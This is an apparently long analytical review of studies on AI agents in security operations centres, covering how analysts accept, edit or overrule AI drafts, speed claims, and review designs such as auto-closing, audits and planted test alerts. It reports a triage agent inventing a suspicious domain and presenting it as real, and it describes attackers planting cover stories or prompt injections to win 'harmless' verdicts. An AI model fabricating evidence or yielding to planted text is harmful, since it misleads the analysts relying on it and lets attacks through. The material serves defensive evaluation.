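In the trial by Edelman and colleagues, participants investigated a ransomware attack and an email fraud, and a randomly chosen half had Microsoft's Copilot. At equal accuracy, professionals with Copilot worked about 23% faster. On the multiple-choice questions, professionals scored 9.74 out of 15 with Copilot and 9.07 without it. Novices gained much more, scoring 9.67 with Copilot and 7.15 without it. Nearly all the professionals' improvement came from questions about what scripts did. Copilot made no significant difference to their accuracy on the other two sets of questions.

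Participants also wrote a summary of the incident and could paste in Copilot's version. A language model counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained. Professionals included 6.95 facts with Copilot and 4.67 without it, while novices included 10.6 with it and 5.9 without. But the researchers did not have the model check for unsupported claims, so a summary with ten key facts and an invented server address would have scored the same for content as one with ten key facts and no mistakes. The trial therefore does not show that participants corrected Copilot's errors before submitting its text, and the high scores may partly reflect how much of that text they pasted in.

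The novices also overestimated how much time Copilot saved them. Their average estimate was 38 minutes, but the group without it took only about five minutes longer. Some people in that group gave up, which made the measured saving smaller than the real one, though probably not by enough to explain the difference. Microsoft later ran a similar trial with IT administrators, which again measured productivity (Bono and Xu, 2024, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*).

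The Cloud Security Alliance's trial is closer to how SOCs use agents now. Participants investigated two alerts that had already gone to a senior analyst, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Half of them, chosen at random, used Dropzone AI's agent, and the others used standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft. The group with the agent took 58 minutes on the first alert and 30 on the second, compared with 105 and 78 for the other group.

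The accuracy figures differ between sources. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* gives accuracy on the first alert as 68% without the agent and 97% with it, and on the second as 63% and 85%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) has the same figures for the group with the agent, but 86% and 81% for the group without it. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) gives the improvement as 22% on the first alert and 29% on the second, whereas Dropzone AI's figures give 29 and 22 percentage points. The agent improved accuracy in all three accounts, but the improvement on the second alert could be anywhere from 4 to 29 percentage points.

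Accounts of Dropzone AI's role also differ. The company says in one article that it commissioned the study, while its *CSA Benchmark Study First Proof of AI's Real Impact in the SOC* calls the study independent. The Cloud Security Alliance says that its own researchers analysed the data and that Dropzone AI supported the project but had no influence on the content. Even so, the results of a study of two alerts depend heavily on which alerts the researchers choose.

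Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which Virtualization Review takes as a sign that participants did not rely on the agent too much. But, as with the Swimlane survey, confidence doesn't measure how often people catch wrong conclusions, and the trial included no deliberately wrong conclusions to test this.

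## What analysts do with AI drafts in working centres

Participants in an experiment like Bono's phishing trial know that no real network is at risk. Analysts in a working SOC close real tickets under their own names, and they may use the same tool for months. Field studies can record what these analysts do with the AI's drafts, but the researchers usually don't know which drafts were wrong.

The most detailed field study so far, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), covers about fourteen months in a large university's SOC. Most of the analysts are students who work 10 to 20 hours a week. Two doctoral students took jobs as junior analysts and built an AI agent around the routine they learned. Other analysts could use the agent during the last four months.

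### From a ticket to a draft report

An analyst gives the agent, called the Companion, a ticket number. If the alert is about a campus machine contacting a suspicious address, the Companion looks the address up in threat intelligence services and searches the SIEM for the machine. It then identifies the device that was using the machine's network address at the time, and the device's owner. Finally, it drafts a closing report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommended action. It can read data but can't block an address or close a ticket. It ran on small models inside the SOC, mostly GLM-4.7-Flash, so that no sensitive data left the network.

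The analyst can question the draft, ask for more searches or ignore the draft before filing a report. Banstola and colleagues compared the draft with the filed report for 108 tickets from the period up to 31 July 2026. Six analysts worked on these tickets, and three of them handled 100 between them. Use of the Companion was voluntary, and the SOC's managers offered it only to analysts they considered experienced, all with at least six months in the job, to reduce the risk that users would miss its mistakes.

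### What survived into the closing report

| Part of the draft | Tickets in which it survived | Share of all 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommendation | 74 | 69% |

Analysts usually either kept a draft nearly whole or rewrote most of it. They filed 35 drafts almost word for word and wrote 10 reports from scratch. In the other 63 tickets they kept part of the text. The most common edit, made in 20 tickets, was to remove the recommended action and leave the rest nearly unchanged.

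Analysts who rejected a draft's recommendation reused almost as much of its text as those who accepted it, so text reuse is a poor measure of agreement. A SOC that compared only the wording would conclude that its analysts accepted nine drafts in ten, although they disagreed with a third of the verdicts.

The 69% also overstates how often analysts accepted a proposed action. The Companion classified 38 alerts as harmless and recommended no action for them, so analysts had none to delete. Analysts deleted the proposed action from 34 of the other 70 drafts, nearly half. In two of those cases the action was no longer needed, for example because the account was already disabled.

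### Almost every correction went towards "harmless"

The study's counts make it possible to work out how analysts closed the tickets for each verdict in the draft:

| Verdict in the draft | Closed as harmless | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of the changes made the alert less serious. They did not overturn a single "harmless" draft.

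Many of the changes were probably right. In 15 of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as harmless, a device had contacted a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a computer on a private network reachable from outside. Students often set up such tunnels for their own projects. The analysts knew this, and Banstola and colleagues attribute the Companion's uncertainty to its lack of such local knowledge.

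However, hackers use the same tunnels to control infected machines, a risk noted in one of the alerts. "Students do this all the time" is a good reason to expect a harmless cause, but it doesn't distinguish a student's tunnel from an attacker's. The study doesn't report what else the analysts checked in these cases.

In all 26 tickets, the analysts also deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain. Someone who later investigates the same device will find a report that describes the earlier alert as harmless, with no hint of doubt. The deletion could also mislead software. One security chief interviewed for another study suggested having a model triage alerts by comparing them with past ones, and a model that learned from these tickets would treat all 26 alerts as definitely harmless.

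Outright conflicts were rare. In seven tickets, the draft labelled the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear mistake by the Companion and the other six matters of judgment. In four of the six, the firewall had already dropped the incoming traffic, which came from large cloud providers. The traffic matched a known attack pattern, but the sender's address had a clean reputation. The Companion gave more weight to the pattern, while the analysts saw no need to act on blocked traffic.

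### Why screenshots changed how analysts used the drafts

Analysts ran only three tickets through the first version of the Companion in more than four weeks. It reported its search results as text, and although the text was correct, analysts did not want to rely on it. One analyst insisted on repeating the searches by hand, which defeated the purpose of the tool.

The analysts' own reports had always included screenshots from the services they consulted, so on 28 May the researchers added software that opens the page behind each lookup and saves a screenshot with the draft. Over the next nine weeks, analysts ran 105 tickets through the Companion and kept at least some of its screenshots in 95. Later in the summer, they were using it for almost half the SOC's tickets.

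A screenshot is better evidence than a sentence written by the model because the Companion's model produces only text, and separate software captures the image from the original source. An analyst can see within seconds that the lookup took place and what it returned. Source references written by a model don't offer this assurance because they can also be wrong.

Analysts also kept more of a draft when they had rewritten the Companion's standing instructions to suit their own routine and preferred layout. The researchers scored the similarity between draft and filed report on a scale where even a report written from scratch gets about 50%, because it mentions the same machines and addresses. The median was 98.2% for the 55 tickets where analysts had written their own instructions and 69.8% for the 38 that used the original ones. Banstola and colleagues see this as growing trust in a tool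 that analysts had adapted to their needs, but it may just mean that a draft in an analyst's own style needs less editing. Neither explanation implies that the draft was more accurate.

Screenshots also have limits, as the Companion's one clear mistake among the seven conflicts illustrates. A Windows computer had contacted a legitimate website that shows visitors their public network address. Password-stealing malware also uses such sites, so a rule raised an alert, which linked to a page about one malicious program as background. The Companion looked up that program and reported it as if it were on the computer, even though a search of the computer, also reported in the draft, had found no matching activity. A screenshot of the page about the program would have been genuine but irrelevant to this computer.

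A screenshot also can't show a search that the Companion should have run but didn't. If an attacker has planted a cover story in a log, a screenshot of the log will include the story and may make it more convincing.

### The invented domain

In one of the tunnel tickets, the Companion listed as suspicious a web domain that the model had made up. The domain had the right form for a Cloudflare tunnel, but it appeared neither in the alert nor in the search results. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from the real findings, and the analyst discovered it was invented only by asking where it had come from.

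This was the only fabrication the researchers recorded in the 108 tickets, so no analyst is known to have missed one. But analysts rarely asked this kind of question. They sent the Companion a follow-up message in only 17 tickets, most often to request raw evidence (six times) or a different format or length (five times). The researchers recorded only one request to explain a source or method, presumably in this ticket.

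Two other mistakes were much easier to notice because both made a tool call fail with an error. The Companion once gave a network address to a tool that accepts only domains, and once called a tool by the wrong name. A made-up domain causes no error, but a reader who compares each claim with the images could notice that it has no screenshot.

### Whether the analysts stayed vigilant

Banstola and colleagues say that their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The analysts distrusted the drafts until they could see the sources, changed verdicts they disagreed with and caught some mistakes. The data also support this view, since analysts added at least one screenshot of their own in 51 tickets and filled in details that the Companion's searches had missed in 12. They clearly did some checking without messaging the Companion, so the figure of 17 tickets understates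 how often they checked its work.

But this evidence mostly concerns drafts that were too alarming. An analyst who assumed that most alerts are harmless would also accept every "harmless" draft and downgrade many of the others, though that assumption doesn't explain the 22 alerts that analysts left as malicious. The more dangerous error occurs when the Companion labels a real attack harmless. If an analyst accepted such a draft, the study would count it as a match between the two verdicts.

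Nobody independently checked the accepted drafts, so it is unknown whether there were any such errors. If 2% of the Companion's "harmless" verdicts were wrong, the chance that the 38 drafts included at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.98³⁸ ≈ 54%

If only one in 1,000 were wrong, the chance would be about 4%. The analysts may well have had no missed attack to catch, in which case their record on "harmless" drafts doesn't measure their vigilance. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. That would help find wrong verdicts, but it might find none among so few tickets.

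The conditions also favoured careful use. The analysts were experienced volunteers who chose which tickets to give the Companion, and the people who had built it worked beside them. The SOC had not officially approved the tool, so the analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust may change once managers approve such a system. Some analysts already depended on it. Near the end of the study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

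A study of a company's SOC gives a similar impression but has less data. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in a multinational company, where two doctoral students built AI tools with the security staff. Two of the researchers also worked on the university study. The 18 participants included analysts, managers and members of neighbouring teams.

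Hahn and colleagues found that analysts treated the tools' output as a hypothesis. Before relying on it, they considered whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results and whether checking it took more work than using it saved. Analysts complained when an early version of a tool for writing SIEM searches filled in generic or invented values. The researchers did not count how many wrong outputs analysts accepted, so their findings do not show how well the checks worked.

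One participant, a new recruit, began investigations with a tool that suggests an incident's root cause, and thought it could help train other beginners. The university's managers had kept the Companion away from beginners because beginners might miss errors.

### What practitioners admit

Practitioners worry about this too. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). They spoke to seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models.

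The interviewers asked them to rate the impact and likelihood of five risks: hallucinations, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could cause an analyst to miss an attack. One security chief's remark, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," is the source of the study's title.

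The ranking covers only those five risks. The researchers left out prompt injection because they considered it a method of attack rather than a consequence of using a model. Many participants raised it anyway, so it is unclear whether they would have ranked it above over-reliance. The researchers also defined over-reliance to participants as "excessive dependence" that may reduce necessary oversight, and that wording makes it hard to call the risk small.

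A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. Thurner and colleagues grouped the reasons that participants gave for over-reliance into seven human causes:

| Cause | How it leads to unchecked output |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarity | Constant use makes analysts less able to check for themselves |
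| Normalisation | As trust grows, analysts gradually slip into accepting output uncritically |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut when the workload is heavy |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less attention to spare for critical evaluation |
| Persuasive presentation | A model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer |
| Shared responsibility | Analysts feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI system |

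These are the participants' own explanations, and the interviews can't show how much each cause contributes. Two of the explanations, lack of expertise and shared responsibility, fit the results of the experiments on radiologists and on students in a flight simulator.

Familiarity and normalisation are harder to study in an experiment because they develop over months. One SOC manager described how they might develop. People find that a model works in daily life and start using it for security. Eventually they skip a review because that is easier, then skip another, until the model makes more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The university study lasted long enough to look for early signs, such as analysts changing fewer verdicts as the weeks passed, but Banstola and colleagues don't report whether that happened.

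Participants disagreed about who can use these tools safely. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought the tools were most useful to junior staff. Both could be right, because junior staff can learn more from a model's explanation than experts can but are less able to judge whether it is correct.

A majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms, so that a person would make the final decision on anything doubtful. The Companion was cautious in roughly this way, labelling 70 of 108 alerts uncertain or malicious. Analysts downgraded 34 of those 70. A cautious model gives analysts the chance to catch an attack, but also a lot of practice at overruling warnings.

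### Safeguards people recommend but don't use

Interview participants recommended far more safeguards than they used. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, but only one reported using it. Several suggested training a model on their own data, but none had done it. Almost all thought running models on their own machines would easily prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services. One security chief said employees forwarded data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT.

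Running a model locally protects sensitive data but doesn't help an analyst notice a wrong verdict. Retrieval could reduce errors caused by missing local knowledge. For example, one manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, and retrieving a list of scheduled jobs would probably have helped.

Human review was the main safeguard that participants described as existing practice. One engineer said that experienced colleagues manually cross-checked the model's output. Interviews are worst at verifying this safeguard, and Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check. People have little reason to invent an embarrassing habit, so the few who admitted to skipping checks are more believable than those who said that someone always reviews the output.

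Many participants wanted to see a model's reasons and sources so they could check its verdict, but one engineer pointed out that a model can reason persuasively even when it is wrong. The Companion's screenshots partly avoid this problem because an analyst can look at the evidence without reading the model's argument.

### How much time the drafts save

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time they spent on a ticket. Two of them closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, compared with their own estimates for manual work of 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, longer than the 8 minutes this analyst had estimated for a routine ticket and about the same as the estimate for a complex one. The recorded times include periods when analysts turned to other work, so the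 actual effort was probably lower. Nobody timed the same analysts on comparable tickets without the tool.

The same team had tried a direct comparison with an earlier version. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a paper for a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, report that the agent reduced the time per ticket by about 40%. The two researchers who had built the agent divided eight real tickets between them and worked through each one twice, once by hand and once with the agent. They alternated which came first. When they started by hand, the agent's time was 56% lower, but when they started with the agent, it was only 4% lower. The averages, each from four tickets, show why:

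| | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First time through the ticket | 15.9 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| Second time through the ticket | 10.4 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

Having worked on a ticket before saved about as much time as using the agent. On first attempts alone, tickets took 37% less time with the agent, which is close to the reported figure, although this compares different tickets. The result is plausible but rests on very little data, and people who built a tool are likely to be unusually good at using it.

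The paper also describes a draft that would have caused trouble if accepted. An alert warned of a possible attack on a web server's database, and the agent called the alert malicious and recommended isolating the server. The researcher told it to check the traffic. The supposed attack was a request for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. A reviewer who cared only about speed would have skipped this extra step.

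Microsoft has much larger samples, drawn from its customers' daily work. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted the company's Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. In the third month after adoption, the average time to resolve an incident was about 30% lower among adopters. The p-value was 0.0487, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the differences in the first two months were not significant. If the tool had no effect and the months were independent, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one significant result in three months. But staff may need time to learn a new tool, which would produce the same pattern.

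The researchers state that they can't establish cause and effect. An organisation that buys Copilot may also be hiring analysts or reorganising its SOC, and either could shorten investigations. Microsoft's marketing document *From Alert Fatigue to Proactive Defense* omits this warning and presents the 30% as a benefit that organisations using Copilot report.

### What speed measures leave out

The 2024 study didn't measure whether analysts resolved the incidents correctly, and mistakes can lower the average resolution time. Real intrusions take far longer to handle than false alarms, so missing even a few can make a SOC look much faster. Suppose a SOC closes 99 harmless incidents in 10 minutes each and spends 10 hours on one real intrusion, for an average of 15.9 minutes. If an analyst mistakes the intrusion for a harmless incident and closes it in 10 minutes, the average falls by 37%, to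 10 minutes. The study also included only incidents that organisations resolved within 12 hours, which probably excluded many of the most serious.

Analysts can also save time in different ways, and closing times alone don't show which. One of the university analysts said the Companion took over the boring steps and left more time to study each ticket in depth. Another analyst might save the same number of minutes by not reading the evidence.

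A second Microsoft study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), tried to address accuracy by examining how often organisations reopened closed incidents. A reopened incident suggests that the first decision was wrong. Adoption of the AI tool was associated with 68% fewer reopenings, but this result depended on which incidents the researchers included. Without their filters, the reduction was 18.9% and was not statistically significant.

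The study also found 23% fewer alerts per incident among adopters. In its brochure, Microsoft interprets this as analysts stopping attacks earlier, before they set off more alerts. That is possible, but Bono and colleagues again warn that other differences between organisations could explain the association.

Even a reliable fall in reopenings would not necessarily mean that analysts were making fewer mistakes. An organisation reopens an incident only if someone notices a problem with the first decision, so an attack mistaken for harmless activity counts as a correct closure until someone notices the error. If analysts trust the tool more and recheck fewer closed incidents, reopenings will fall even if they miss just as many attacks.

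## Ways to arrange review so that errors are caught

A SOC can have analysts judge every alert without AI, show them the model's verdict on each one, or let the model close the alerts it considers harmless. Bono's phishing trial compared the first two directly, and its results allow an estimate for the third.

### Three ways to handle 1,000 reported emails

Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are attacks, and the agent's recall and precision are both 80%. That share of attacks is roughly the proportion in Bono's sample, and Bono describes the 80% figures as close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples. The agent labels 120 emails "malicious", of which 96 are attacks and 24 are false alarms. It labels the other 880 "not malicious", including the 24 attacks it missed.

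In the trial, analysts without the agent caught 82% of the attacks that it had judged correctly and 83% of those with a planted wrong verdict. Analysts who saw the verdicts caught 88% and 54%. With auto-closing, analysts read only the emails that the agent calls malicious, so they catch 88% of the 96 attacks among them and none of the other 24:

Analysts alone: 96 × 0.82 + 24 × 0.83 ≈ 98.6

Analysts who see every verdict: 96 × 0.88 + 24 × 0.54 ≈ 97.4

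Auto-closing: 96 × 0.88 + 24 × 0 ≈ 84.5

The same method gives the number of harmless emails that analysts would wrongly call malicious:

| Arrangement | Emails read | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 1,000 | 99 | 21 | 311 |
| Analysts who see every verdict | 1,000 | 97 | 23 | 133 |
| Auto-closing | 120 | 84 | 36 | 13 |

Showing analysts the model's verdicts hardly changes the number of attacks caught but more than halves the false alarms. Auto-closing alerts misses about 14 more attacks than analysts working alone, but saves analysts 88% of the reading.

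Bono's own summary makes auto-closing look better. It reports unaided recall as 79%, or 95 attacks in 120 instead of 99. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates that auto-closing lowers recall by 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.497). But that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −16 to +8 points, so auto-closing could miss as many as 19 more attacks in every 120 or catch as many as 9 more. Bono gave 3 points either way as an example of an acceptable difference, and the trial was too small to show that the true difference is within that range.

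The estimate that auto-closing would catch 84 attacks is also uncertain, because it assumes that a correct "malicious" verdict helps analysts recognise an attack. The difference between 88% and 82% may be due to chance. If the true rate is 82%, auto-closing would catch 79.

### The case for auto-closing

Many SOCs don't have time to read 1,000 emails. Analysts who work without the agent and read the emails in random order catch about one attack for every ten emails. If they have time for only 120, they catch 12 attacks, but they would catch 84 if they read the 120 that the agent picks out. To catch that many without the agent, they would have to read about 860. If they skipped about 28% of the 1,000 emails, the share of alerts left uninvestigated in Prophet Security's survey, they would catch 71 attacks, fewer than with auto-closing.

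Bono makes a similar argument based on productivity. Even with the agent's recall and precision at 80% and a fifth of the emails malicious, analysts found 3.1 times as many attacks per minute with auto-closing as they did without the agent. Bono attributes 83% of this gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

Bono also argues that analysts are likely to agree with the agent about the emails it has cleared, so having them read those emails brings "minimal" benefit. The trial's own rates suggest a larger benefit. Analysts who read the 880 cleared emails would find 13 of the 24 missed attacks, or one for every 68 emails. At a minute per email, that is a little over an hour of work per attack. They would also call about nine harmless emails malicious for each attack they found, which adds work, but a company that fears a stolen password could reasonably accept that.

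### The case against it

An analyst who wrongly accepts a "harmless" verdict has at least seen the email and might remember it when something else goes wrong. If the software closes the email itself, no analyst has seen it, and the statistics record the mistake as a correct closure and as time saved. A SOC could miss 24 attacks in every 1,000 reports for a year and conclude from its own figures that the agent works well.

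Attackers can also try to get a "harmless" verdict from the agent. If the system automatically closes alerts with that verdict, a phishing email only has to fool the agent, whereas it would also have to fool a person if analysts read everything. An attacker who can get the same product can test emails against it beforehand.

David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that prompt injection may never go away. Programmers can stop SQL injection by telling the database which text is data, but a language model does not separate data from instructions. David C therefore recommends limiting what a model can do if someone fools it, and not using one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

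He also passes on a design rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A model that reads text from an outsider should have no more authority than that outsider. The sender of a phishing email has no authority to close the report about it, so by this rule a model that has read the email shouldn't either. Taken strictly, the rule would forbid auto-closing nearly all email reports and any alert whose logs contain text written by an attacker.

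### How recall and planted text change the balance

If r is the agent's recall, the number of attacks caught out of 120 is

120 × (0.88r + 0.54(1 − r)) when analysts see every verdict, and

120 × 0.88r with auto-closing.

Planted text lowers r. Canale's cover stories, which were in security logs rather than emails, succeeded against 17% of the targeted attacks with Gemini 4 and, after eight attempts, against 56% with a smaller model. The first two rows below apply those rates to the 96 attacks that the agent would otherwise recognise:

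| Situation | Agent's recall | Caught when analysts see every verdict | Caught with auto-closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover stories that work 56% of the time | 35% | 79 | 37 |
| Cover stories that work 17% of the time | 66% | 92 | 70 |
| No planted text | 80% | 97 | 84 |
| Better agent | 90% | 102 | 95 |
| Better agent | 95% | 104 | 100 |
| Perfect agent | 100% | 106 | 106 |

Analysts working alone catch about 99 attacks in every row, provided the planted text doesn't fool them too. Showing them the model's verdicts catches more attacks than this only when the model's recall is above about 83%, and auto-closing does so only above about 93%. Both thresholds would be lower for a SOC that can't read every alert.

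The middle column is probably too optimistic at both ends. It assumes analysts will keep catching 54% of the attacks the agent misses. But they may check less as the agent improves, and attacks that fool a very good agent are likely to be hard for people to catch too. A cover story that convinces the agent may also convince the analyst, especially if the agent repeats it in its explanation.

An agent with an average recall of 95% can have much lower recall on the attacks that matter most. Most phishing is crude and untargeted, so a SOC could measure 95% recall across all reports even if the few senders who had studied its agent got through half the time. Auto-closing therefore makes more sense for alerts that contain no text from outsiders, and for alerts that nobody would have read anyway. The SOC needs an effective way to review the rest.

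### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Analysts who commit to their own answer before seeing the model's have something to compare it with. Requiring them to do so is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research showing that such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for one-off decisions. However, in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who least enjoy effortful thinking (those with a low "need for cognition").

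Bono's rates suggest that if analysts judged the 880 cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdicts, and did as well as the control group, they would catch 20 of the 24 missed attacks. Together with the 84, that makes 104, more than in any of the three arrangements. But they would also call about 300 harmless emails malicious. Once they saw the agent's verdicts, they would have some 320 disagreements to resolve, and because only one in 16 would be a real attack, they would soon learn to give in to the agent.

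*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier findings that the most effective measures against over-reliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. If analysts must enter their own answer before seeing the model's verdict, those with a long queue could enter anything just to see it. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, warn of under-reliance, where experienced analysts who distrust AI ignore good advice that arrives late.

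A short pause is less intrusive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which users whose trust in the AI exceeded 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could answer. They relied less on wrong recommendations, and their final decisions improved. Pausing on all 880 cleared emails would take about two and a half hours, so it matters that the pause applied only when trust was high. To do the same, a SOC would need a way to estimate trust, such as how long an analyst has gone without overruling the agent. Ibrahim and colleagues list lighter kinds of friction, such as an extra click at an important decision.

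The software can also present evidence without giving a verdict. ContextBuddy selects the information likely to matter for an alert and shows the evidence for and against each type of attack, but doesn't recommend an answer. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified network traffic 21.1% more accurately with it and took 24% less time. This is encouraging, but the gain may have come from the choice of information rather than the lack of a verdict. The tool was also trained to select information using simulated analysts rather than real ones.

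### Showing the evidence beside each claim

More explanation does not necessarily help people catch errors. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five other studies with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes this as weighing effort against benefit, with people relying on an AI less when they can easily verify its advice.

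This probably makes explanations less useful for "harmless" verdicts, because they give the analyst nothing specific to check. Bono reproduces one that says all analysis found no evidence of phishing and the content fits legitimate marketing. An analyst could verify that only by re-examining the email.

A useful display would therefore put the original record beside each claim, as the university SOC did with screenshots, and list every search, including those that found nothing. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study in which breaking a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped people verify it. For an alert, the steps would show that the model had searched only one hour of records from one laptop, and the analyst could widen the search.

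The display takes work to build and uses more screen space. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that clickable sources influence trust, and they may do so even when an attacker wrote the record.

### Marking what the attacker could have written

If a summary says "a scheduled security test caused these requests", the interface can mark "scheduled security test" as text from the visitor, so that the analyst can check whether anything inside the company confirms it. Untrusted text can also be tagged for the model. Such tagging sharply reduced some attacks on GPT-4o-mini but had almost no effect on others. David C says that marking outside text can make injection harder but can't stop it.

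The evidence for this measure comes from models, and people may respond differently. The measure also becomes less useful as it marks more text. In a phishing report, the attacker wrote almost everything, so analysts would see many warnings and learn to ignore them. Marking only the claims that support a "harmless" verdict, and only where no internal record confirms them, would reduce the number of warnings.

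### Stating uncertainty

An analyst needs to know how doubtful a verdict is and how much doubt is acceptable. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive the second from the costs of the two errors. The software should escalate an alert when the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

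If missing an attack is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, an alert should go to an analyst whenever the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. An alert that the model considers 90% likely to be harmless should therefore still go to an analyst. The threshold would be 20% with the 4-to-1 scoring in Bono's trial, and about 1% at 100 to 1. "90% confident" on its own leaves out the threshold and sounds like a reason to close the alert.

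Chowdhury and Tanvir also report that misleading confidence displays increase missed attacks, but their experiment used fixed rules in place of analysts. The rule for a normal display escalated alerts with a probability of at least 50%, and the rule for a misleading display required at least 70%. Raising the threshold cannot reduce the number of missed attacks, so the result follows from the set-up. Their extra safeguard, which escalates alerts with a probability between 45% and 55%, has no effect because the 9% threshold already escalates all of them.

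The formula is sound, but it needs probabilities that match how often attacks occur. Language models often estimate these poorly, as Canale found with the small Gemini model, and an attacker who misleads a model may also raise its confidence. A low threshold also sends analysts far more alerts. Analysts may also handle uncertainty badly. Participants in Tariq and colleagues' experiment ignored some hedged answers that were correct, and the university analysts deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty from their reports.

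### Sampling the alerts that the model closed

A SOC can find errors among auto-closed emails by having analysts recheck a random sample. If they recheck a tenth of the 880 closed emails, their sample will contain, on average, 2.4 of the 24 attacks the agent missed. Analysts who can't see the agent's verdict would catch about two of these if they detect attacks at the control group's rate, and the SOC would estimate 20 missed attacks in total. If they could see the verdict, they would catch only 1.3, and the estimate would fall to 13. The SOC should therefore hide the verdict from analysts during the recheck.

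The audit adds 88 emails to the 120 that analysts already read. It catches very few attacks, and its main use is to measure how many are missed, so that the SOC can decide when to stop auto-closing. The sample has to be random for this, because analysts who pick the alerts that look odd will find more attacks but can't tell how many they missed among the rest.

Auditors need much larger samples to detect rare errors. If they find no attacks in a random sample of 300 closed alerts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of closed alerts are attacks (the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size), assuming that they recognise every attack. In the earlier example, one of 9,891 closed alerts was an attack, and an audit of 5% of them would have a 5% chance of including it. A random sample is also unlikely to include an alert from an attacker who targets the SOC only once. Auditors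 could take a second, larger sample from closed alerts that contain outsiders' text or concern important machines, as long as they report the results of the two samples separately.

### Inserting known test cases

A SOC can repeat Bono's method in daily work by putting old attacks into the queue with a "harmless" verdict and recording how often analysts accept the wrong verdict. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

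The tests may also keep analysts alert. In the earlier example, an analyst who rechecked "harmless" verdicts found a mistake about once in 200 working days. With one test a week, there would be a mistake to find about 40 times as often. Students in Skitka's flight experiment who expected more failures tended to make fewer errors.

A single analyst's score is too imprecise to be of much use. If someone accepts 9 of 20 planted verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66%. A team needs nearly 100 tests to estimate its acceptance rate to within 10 percentage points, so it makes more sense to measure the team than to rank individuals. Someone also has to prepare realistic cases and make sure nobody disconnects a real machine because of a simulated attack.

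Analysts may learn to recognise test alerts, for example because the dates are stale or the affected computer doesn't exist, and then be careful only with those. Tests based on old attacks also don't measure how analysts would handle a new cover story, so red teamers should write some of the cases. Where the model closes alerts by itself, the SOC has to insert test alerts before the model's review. Inserting them later would measure the analysts' vigilance on alerts that the model might have closed before they saw them.

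### Adding a second reviewer

A second analyst helps only by noticing something the first did not. When analysts see every verdict, the first analyst finds 13 of the 24 attacks the agent missed. If a second analyst had the same 54% success rate and made mistakes independently of the first, they would find 6 of the remaining 11. To do so, they would have to read about 750 more emails that both the agent and the first analyst had called harmless, or about 125 per attack found, almost twice as many as the first analyst needed.

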